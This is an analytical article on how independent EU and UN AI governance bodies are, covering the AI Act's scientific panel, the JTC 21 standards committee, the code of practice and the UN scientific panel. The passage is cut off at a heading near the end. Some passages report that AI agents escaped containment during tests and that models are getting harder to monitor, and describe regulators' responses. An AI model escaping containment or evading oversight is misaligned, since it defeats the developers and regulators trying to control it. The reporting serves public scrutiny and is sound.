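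This is the clearest dissent by members of any European AI panel so far, and it was directed at both the industry members and the sponsor. It also did the Commission fairly little harm. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* includes a disclaimer that the group is solely responsible for the text and that the text is not the Commission's official position, although Commission staff helped to prepare it. A sponsor can easily tolerate criticism of a document it has already disowned. The dissenters also did not have to test a company's product or report its failings, so the episode reveals little about whether the group could have published an adverse finding.

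### What reached the AI Act

The group had more influence on the law than its critics expected in 2019. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act derived its requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, robustness and transparency, from the group's guidelines. The preamble to the final Act of 2024 cites the guidelines' seven principles as non-binding.

The group also returned to one of the red lines in June 2019, two months after the guidelines, when its second report called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals with AI. The Act now prohibits social scoring, but it does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military uses. Campaigners and members of the European Parliament also wanted the ban on scoring, so the group cannot take all the credit. But industry's success in April 2019 was smaller than it looked at the time, because it had softened a voluntary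 text and the binding rules were still to come.

### Choosing the scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set up a panel of independent experts to help enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for the panel. The Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025, received hundreds by mid-September, and appointed 60 people on 1 June 2026.

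Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, criticised the selection process while the Commission was still choosing the panel's members. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), he wrote that member states had used their power to approve the regulation to demand national quotas. Each EU country gets between one and three seats if it has a suitable applicant, and at least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Zenner doubted that states as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert in advanced AI. He also complained that earlier European expert groups had consisted of generalists, and wanted people who had tested frontier models from outside the companies that build them.

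The quotas limited whom the European Commission could appoint, but not severely. Its list of members includes at least one national of each of the 27 EU countries. Forty-nine of the 60 count towards the four-fifths rule, one more than the minimum, so the Commission gave outsiders nearly all the places it could. The outsiders include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two Americans. The quotas probably make the panel less expert, but they make it harder for any one government to fill it with allies. At least two members, Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz, had also sat on the High-Level Expert Group.

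### The rule on independence from developers

During their term, members may not be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including those of close family members, and update the declaration if their circumstances change. The Commission must publish the declarations with the members' CVs, and it offers them for download. It had refused to release the first group's declarations.

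The rule does not cover former jobs. Miles Brundage, one of the American members, worked at OpenAI until 2024. A declaration should reveal any shares such a member still holds.

It also applies to the expert, not the expert's employer. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm, and Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which does similar work in London. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reported that the Commission had quietly hired METR and other specialists to help its regulators spot models evading human oversight. Such an evaluator needs developers' goodwill to see unreleased models and may also have the Commission as a client. But these are the people Zenner wanted, and a panel without them would have had to take the companies' word on technical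 questions. The regulation deals with such conflicts mostly case by case. The Commission considers them when it picks members for a particular task, so someone whose employer tests a company's models can stay on the panel without working on that company's file.

### What the Commission controls

Members serve for 24 months and can be reappointed, with no stated limit. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no power to dismiss one for holding an unwelcome opinion. However, when the first terms end in mid-2028, it can decline to reappoint such a member without giving a reason.

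The members choose their leaders by recommending them to the Commission, which then appoints them. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës, who runs the non-profit The Future Society, as vice-chair. The chair and vice-chair can each serve at most two terms.

Pay gives the Commission little influence over the panel's members. Most have academic jobs, and the Commission pays only those it appoints as rapporteur (the lead author on a task) or contributor, and only for work requested by the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act on general-purpose models. A member who spends a month preparing a warning that the AI Office did not ask for gets nothing beyond any travel expenses. This will not stop a salaried professor from preparing one, but the panel will find time for the Commission's questions more easily than for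 its own.

The Commission's strongest control is over information. If a rapporteur needs a developer's documents, at least a third of the members (20 people) must authorise a request. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission demands the documents from the company, and only the rapporteur and contributors may read them, for a limited time. If it refuses, the panel can't compel it to make the demand, but the Office must explain its decision to the panel. It must also report regularly on requests and refusals to the AI Board, where member states sit. The panel is still much better placed than New York's task force, whose members could only ask city officials for information.

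### The qualified alert

The panel's only formal power to act without the Commission's permission, and perhaps against its wishes, is the "qualified alert", a warning to the AI Office about a particular model. The procedure has five steps, drawn from the implementing regulation and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

1. Any members may start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. They need reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's class of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs there if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.
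2. The panel votes. At least 31 of the 60 members must be in favour.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure online channel. The alert must identify a point of contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process it, counted from the day it receives a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it.
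5. The AI Office either launches a measure or closes the alert. It can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model itself or request changes, and the Commission can also classify the model as one with systemic risk. Before acting, the AI Office must inform the AI Board. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, then consults the chair and appoints three panel members to advise on the measure.

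The Commission therefore has to consider an alert but does not have to act on it. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert. The Commission must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", but it is unclear whether that includes alerts. An alert has to concern a particular developer's model and would usually report a danger, so it is much like an adverse finding, except that it may not be published.

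Obtaining evidence may be harder than winning the vote. Under the regulation's wording, only a rapporteur can request a developer's documents, and the Commission or its secretariat appoints the rapporteur. Members who start an alert on their own initiative may have to rely on public sources, at least until the Commission agrees to help.

No alert had become public by early December 2026. The Commission mentioned none when it described the panel in early November, or in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. Most likely the panel has issued none. It was only six months old, and by the autumn the AI Office was already questioning the developers whose models had caused the most concern, so an alert about them would have added little.

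### The meeting of 9 October 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, the growing difficulty of monitoring what models do, and recursive self-improvement. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in her speech she cited incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. It also reports that the AI Office acted on the panel's advice when it sent its first requests for information, which covered security, external testing and the monitoring of models in use.

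On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, some of which the panel contributed, according to the Commission. The questions covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This topic had been on the agenda on 9 October, which suggests that the discussion had some effect, though the Commission could have thought of the question itself.

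The Commission needed the help. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said that the companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

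Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, from unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Any proceedings will face a legal dispute, because the agents escaped during tests and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face.

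The meeting of 9 October led to better questions, and perhaps to the first proceedings under the Act, but the panel published no opinion about either company. The public knows that the panel helped with the questions only because the Commission chose to mention it. When members first met in person, on 23 November, they were still discussing the scope of their initial work.

### Whether members can criticise in public

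The regulation forbids members to reveal confidential information they acquire through their work, but leaves them free to comment on what is already public. It therefore only partly supports one objection to this design, that members who sign confidentiality declarations and owe their seats to the Commission will be unable to criticise anyone in public.

In September 2026, at a conference during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, Moës and another panel member, Adam Gleave, spoke about the summer's security breaches, including OpenAI's. They said the world had so far avoided a major catastrophe either by sheer chance or because the models had been pursuing very narrow goals, according to El Cronista's *UN*. That month Bengio said the events at Hugging Face raised "serious questions" about how companies train AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about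 the way AI models are currently trained*, though he was speaking as co-chair of a separate UN panel.

These remarks came before the special meeting, when members had probably seen little that was confidential. Members who have read a company's replies will find it harder to speak about that company, because they must be sure that every fact they use is already public. The limit on access helps, because if only a rapporteur and two contributors read a set of documents, the other 57 members can still discuss the case, although they know less about it.

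There is also some evidence of willingness to put pressure on the Commission. By late November The Future Society, which Moës runs, had joined an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the Act fully against frontier developers, with measures up to fines and removal from the market. The letter also complained that the strictest obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. This was a fairly direct challenge to the Commission's caution from the vice-chair's own employer, made after the Commission had appointed him. However, many officials in the AI Office might welcome this kind of criticism, since it calls for them to have more power.

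Individual members can criticise developers and the Commission, as Metzinger could in 2019, but the panel as a body is more constrained. The Commission's secretariat publishes the panel's opinions and may withhold one that would disclose trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". The strategic-interests exception is broad. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. If the Commission wanted to calm a trade dispute, it could describe a harsh opinion on an American developer as strategically sensitive, and members who had read the evidence could not publish it themselves.

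The regulation does not provide for minority opinions. If 29 members wanted to issue an alert and 31 did not, there would be no alert and no official place to record the disagreement. The 29 could still state their view publicly, but without the documents that had persuaded them.

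## European technical standards committees and the EU code of practice

Members of the EU's scientific panel may not work for an AI company. No such rule covers the people who write the technical detail of the AI Act, and many of them work for AI companies. The Act is often vague. For example, it classes systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing as "high-risk" and requires that the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights be acceptable once the company has taken precautions, but it does not say how much risk is acceptable. Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail for high-risk systems, and a code of practice does so for general-purpose models.

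Neither the standards committee nor the code's drafters assess particular companies, so they cannot publish findings against them. The closest they can come to criticising a developer is to write a requirement it would prefer to avoid. Their independence can therefore be judged by how strict the text is and whose objections changed it.

### How a harmonised standard works

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that private standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission made its first request on AI in 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. It amended the request in 2025 to match the final AI Act. Once they finish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and the request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company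 that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities assume it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

A company may ignore the standard, but it must then work out for itself what the law requires and prove that it has complied, so most companies will prefer the standard. Most providers of high-risk systems may also assess their own compliance, so the standard will often be the only detailed test that anyone applies before a product goes on sale. The people who draft it cannot fine a company or demand its documents, but they largely decide what a company must do to comply with the law.

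Since 1985, the EU has used technical standards to fill in the detail of its laws, mostly on the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. The AI Act extends this method to fundamental rights, which are much harder to standardise. Engineers can test whether a toy catches fire, but they have no agreed way to decide how much bias in a hiring tool is too much. Standards therefore tend to prescribe steps for companies to follow, and a company can follow them all and still sell a discriminatory product.

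The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the European Commission must monitor their development in detail. The Commission accepts that duty but says it is not allowed to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the drafters follow the proper procedure and the text matches the law. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after publication.

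### Delegations, fees and votes

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts in its working groups draft the standards. They speak for themselves and their employers, and a convenor judges when they have reached consensus. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote.

To join a delegation, a company or organisation usually pays a membership fee to its national standards body and takes a seat on a "mirror committee", which agrees the country's position. A company with offices in several countries can join several mirror committees. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer group BEUC, recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments when both worked for the same company. Another expert, who asked for anonymity, had heard similar opinions from people representing seven countries and later realised they all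 had the same line manager. Both were unhappy with industry's role, but the rules allow what they describe.

Participants typically pay for their own travel and hotels. EU law tries to compensate for this by recognising four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. According to the Commission, their average yearly grants are €1.65 million for small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for the environment and €366,000 for workers. These grants cover standards on every subject, not only AI.

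None of the four organisations has a vote, but their experts can attend working groups, propose wording, comment on drafts and hold office. Small Business Standards convenes the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. A convenor's power to declare consensus may matter more than one vote among many. But small businesses also sell AI products, so the convenor from Small Business Standards does not represent the people those products might harm.

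When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, as Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and 17 partner and liaison organisations may comment but not vote. Members of the public submit comments through the national bodies. The national bodies then normally vote again on the revised text.

### Counting the members of a committee that publishes no list

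JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own list for *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as members, and added a few from conference biographies and similar pages. They also interviewed more than ten people involved in AI standards.

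Of the 143 people identified, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, a combined 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate group worked for American companies. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the 143, Amazon had two and Google at least one.

The Commission told the researchers that the committee had more than 200 experts, so their list was incomplete. If the committee had 200 members, the share from companies and consultancies would fall to 39% if none of the 57 missing people came from industry, and rise to 68% if all of them did. Consultants are probably more likely than civil servants to mention the committee online, because they advertise this kind of work to clients, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias. The group also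 could not confirm that everyone on its list was a member.

Industry also held more than half the seats on the French and British AI committees and 30 of 52 on the Dutch one, all of which publish their member lists. The British committee had two civil-society members out of 89. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed, but an anonymous member of JTC 21 said that a delegate can present it half-heartedly or ask a well-timed question. In February 2024 Microsoft co-hosted a meeting of all the delegations at its Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November.

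In January 2025 the Commission did not dispute the main finding. It wrote that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. But a year later it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025.

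The two counts may describe much the same committee, although they show different majorities. Moving the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's list out of the industry column leaves corporations with 38% of the places and everyone else with 62%. The disagreement would then be about whether consultants are independent, which depends on who their clients are, and consultants do not have to disclose their clients publicly. It is not clear how the questionnaire classified them, and outsiders cannot check because the results are on a platform that requires a personal login.

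In their reply, which the Commission attached to its letter, CEN and CENELEC mostly defended the process. They pointed out that the public enquiry is open to all interested parties, and that on AI they had gone beyond their usual practice, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their rules still restrict working documents to participating organisations.

### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

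In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the names of the experts' employers and the minutes of one working group, and the Commission answered that it had neither. Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation, but the committee's platform shows them only which national body appointed each expert.

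The campaigners complained to the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. They wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, including declarations of interests. The Commission refused, because a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI. That is a fair objection to a ban, but it does not apply to publishing members' employers. On publication, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which relies on selling standards.

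Anjinho was not satisfied and asked the Commission what legal means it had to demand more openness in her letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, dated 30 April 2026. She wrote that the Court of Justice had ordered public access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November that she had asked the Commission to take action. An Ombudsman's requests do not bind the Commission, though it often complies.

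### A dispute that the largest companies lost

A committee's makeup is only a rough guide to what it produces. The clearest test so far concerned quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act. A Microsoft employee had edited an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. According to an expert who sat on both the European and international committees, American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it.

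Adopting the international standard would have suited companies that already followed it. But the AI Act is about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, while the international standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed possible harm to people against its own opportunities and profit. The argument over adopting it delayed JTC 21's work by more than a year. The Commission assessed the international standard and ruled it unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a European standard instead, EN 18286.

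In this case the government sponsor, the Commission, protected the public from the committee's most powerful members by controlling the outcome. The Commission decides which standards gain legal force, so a committee majority achieves little if the Commission rejects the result. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and also found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. But officials can only reject what they notice, and they are more likely to notice a wrong definition of risk than a weak test in an annex. Company experts will usually understand such a test better than the officials do.

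### Delay and the smaller drafting group

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. That year, a presentation to the Council of the EU projected the first ones for the second half of 2026, although the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The presentation attributed the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts new to writing standards. Some of the delay therefore came from the wider participation that critics had asked for.

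On 30 September 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC froze new projects that did not serve the Commission's request, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In mid-October they told JTC 21 to set up a small group of "already-active experts" to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these drafts for information and final comments. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the second vote.

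Several key participants had already opposed the move by 23 October, MLex reported in *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, described committee members' warnings that the move could undermine consensus. The choice of experts matters because the most active members tend to be those whose employers pay for their time. One officer of a national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write. A formal group of active experts may therefore have changed less in practice than on paper, but it made it harder for anyone else to join in.

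Skipping the second vote matters more to groups without a vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 would in such cases deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. A consumer group could therefore point out a gap at the enquiry and the text could still gain legal force before JTC 21 fixes it, unless the Commission refuses to approve the text. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the four recognised organisations before adopting them.

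The results have been modest. The enquiry on EN 18286 ended on 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Companies gain the presumption of conformity only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference. A later list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still showed the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as drafts.

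Meanwhile the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Virkkunen said the aim was to have standards and guidelines ready before the rules applied (*TRT World's EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* puts the delays at sixteen and twelve months.

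Companies that dislike the high-risk rules therefore gained over a year from the committee's lateness. Some people whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of slowing the work on purpose because they preferred international standards. Nobody has produced proof, and the Council presentation gives ordinary reasons that would be enough to explain the delay. Still, companies on the committee have an incentive not to hurry when the law waits for its standards.

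The Act lets the Commission avoid this problem by writing "common specifications" itself. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw recommend that it do so for digital standards that cause serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

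### How the code of practice came about

The Act called for a code of practice for general-purpose models because standards for them would take years. The AI Office ran the drafting, and in September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, who later joined the scientific panel, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Because the Commission chose them, the thirteen are closer to a government-convened panel than JTC 21 is.

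Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals took part in drafting the EU code of practice. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each. The process was far more open than that of the standards committee JTC 21, because the authors' names and every draft were public. However, model developers also attended separate workshops with the chairs that civil-society groups did not attend.

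The chairs wrote the code's text, so Corporate Europe Observatory exaggerated when it concluded that developers would do the bulk of the work. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, made the opposite complaint, describing the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warning of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". After the first draft, Bengio and his fellow chair Nuria Oliver took a moderate line, arguing that developers, most of them from outside Europe, would have to obey "some basic rules" and mitigate risks that they were uniquely placed to address.

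Pressure grew as the deadline approached. Kroet (2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*) reported that the US government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission to push back against the code. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage. That month, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the Ombudswoman, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

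These complaints concern the Commission more than the chairs. The chairs had no commercial reason to please developers, but they did not control who got a private hearing, who provided administrative support, or how long the Commission would wait.

### One clause across the drafts

The most disputed change concerned discrimination. The code asks developers of the most powerful models to assess "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms the models could cause, and each draft listed the risks to look for.

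| Text | Risks on the main list | Large-scale discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation | On a second list, for companies to consider |
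| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | No separate entry on the main list; companies must consider risks to fundamental rights and decide which are systemic |

Civil-society groups objected that the change made protection of fundamental rights optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025 to protest that the code was narrowing it. They did not get discrimination back on the main list, and the developers, who wanted fewer compulsory assessments, prevailed on this clause.

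That does not prove that the developers caused the change. It can be defended on its merits, since the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate as badly as a new one. The discrimination rules for high-risk systems also cover many of the worst cases, such as hiring, though the EU has now postponed these rules. Automated AI research also left the main list. A developer that assesses loss of control would probably have to consider it anyway, but by October 2026 the Commission was worried enough about AI systems improving themselves to raise the issue with the scientific panel.

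Developers lost on other points. The final text requires outside evaluators to test the most powerful models, with exceptions, for instance when a company can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed. Much of the industry had opposed this requirement. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the final code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

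### Who signed

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary and, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not bring a presumption of conformity, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. In her invitation to sign, Virkkunen said, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

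A day after the code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it (Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*). By early August, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had all signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

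Throughout the drafting, the chairs had to worry that developers would refuse to sign the code, as Meta did. A strict code that nobody signed would have embarrassed the Commission and left each developer to interpret the Act for itself. The chairs therefore had to keep considering what the companies would accept, even though no company paid or appointed them. The usual safeguards, such as declarations of interests, would not remove this dependence on developers.

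### Do workable rules need the developers?

The Commission defends industry's role in standards mainly by arguing that the work requires "highly technical profiles and industry expertise" and that companies are the main users of the result. Much of this is right. Someone who has never trained or deployed an AI system may write a test that laboratories cannot reproduce or require records that are impossible to keep. Small firms would suffer most from such mistakes because they have fewer lawyers to deal with them.

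But JTC 21 gives developers more influence than the need for their knowledge justifies. The code's chairs got that knowledge from workshops and written comments and kept control of the drafting. On JTC 21, company employees supply the information, write much of the text, count towards the consensus and help decide how their countries vote. A company's fifth expert on the committee adds much more to the company's influence than to the committee's knowledge. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, which lets companies that already have an internal policy "set the frame". Their contribution may well be the best available, but it is also the cheapest for them to follow.

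The need for technical expertise is a weak reason for secrecy, since disclosing an engineer's employer doesn't reduce what she knows about testing. If JTC 21 published its members' employers, its drafts and the reasons for major changes, outsiders could compare successive versions of its clauses, as they can with the code. At present they can read a draft standard only at the enquiry stage, after the working groups have settled most of the arguments.

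## The UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

The United Nations names the members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and, in nearly every case, their employers, which is more than outsiders can learn about JTC 21. The panel reviews published research and reports on it to governments, as does the older International AI Safety Report, which the British government started around the time of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU's scientific panel.

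Neither body tests models, so a developer cannot punish it by withdrawing access. But both rely on other people's research, much of it done by developers, and on governments to appoint people and pay for the work.

### How the UN chose 40 members

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries between 25 September and 31 October, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people for their expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, with "due consideration" to candidates whom member states had nominated. No country could have more than two members. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

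Guterres offered the Assembly 40 names for 40 seats, so it could only accept or reject his list. The UN's own offices therefore made the real selection, choosing about one applicant in 65. The UN has published its criteria, but its FAQ does not explain how officials weighed a government's nomination against an applicant's expertise.

Despite the American vote, two Americans sit on the panel, both computer scientists at universities. The US government does not appear among the panel's donors, so it has little to withdraw if it dislikes a finding, though it could discourage American companies from sharing data.

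Members of the UN panel serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The FAQ does not mention pay, but most members have salaries from universities or research institutes, so the UN probably has little control over their income.

Eight of the UN panel's 40 members get income from the AI industry. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov works for Sberbank, the Russian bank behind the GigaChat models, and three more members help to run smaller companies. The EU's scientific panel bars employees of AI companies, while all but one of the 13 people on Trump's science council came from business.

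A promise to take no instructions does little to keep a company's employee independent, because the employee can usually guess what the company would rather not read. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested putting companies on a separate industry council, creating another council for civil society, and allowing at most three experts with industry ties in any working group. That way, the UN could have got most of the companies' technical knowledge without giving their employees a say in the panel's conclusions.

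### The rules that governments left out

In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, describes the bargaining behind the founding resolution. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, but countries disagreed about its independence from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the panel and more say in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text.

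The resolution does not set out how the panel should make its rules. In the UN's scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and settle disagreements. The AI panel has to write such rules itself, under two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. This gives members a good deal of freedom, since no government can rewrite the procedures halfway through a report. But members who come under pressure have no established rule to cite, and members also write the conflict-of-interest policy that will apply to them.

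According to Oweke, governments also did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat, and preferred to draw on the UN agencies that work on AI. The office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, under Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, with help from agencies such as UNESCO. The office's staff also raise the panel's money.

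The panel's scientific work is somewhat separate from its secretariat. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct that work and the UN does not review the panel's findings. Three people from the United Nations University who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters.

### Donors and declarations

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the report for leaving open how the panel secures its independence from industry and from states (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so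 the group was hardly hostile to the idea.

Their complaint about money is correct. The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and admits that without them the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". It does not give amounts, separate cash from help in kind, or set out any conditions. The amounts matter because a donor that provided most of the money could stop the panel's work by not giving again, whereas the panel could probably survive losing one of four equal donors. The conditions matter because a donor that pays for a particular brief has chosen part of the panel's agenda. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or ring-fenced funding, so that nobody can link one government's money to one piece of work.

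According to the FAQ, members of the UN panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. But the UN does not publish the declarations in the report or beside members' biographies, and the FAQ does not identify who checks them.

International scientific bodies differ in how they disclose their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The EU's scientific panel on AI publishes its members' declarations despite the usual objections about privacy. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish declarations too, and to add a standing committee with rules on when a member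 must step aside. The committee is probably more important, because publishing a conflict does not stop the member from drafting the relevant passage.

### Whose failings the report names

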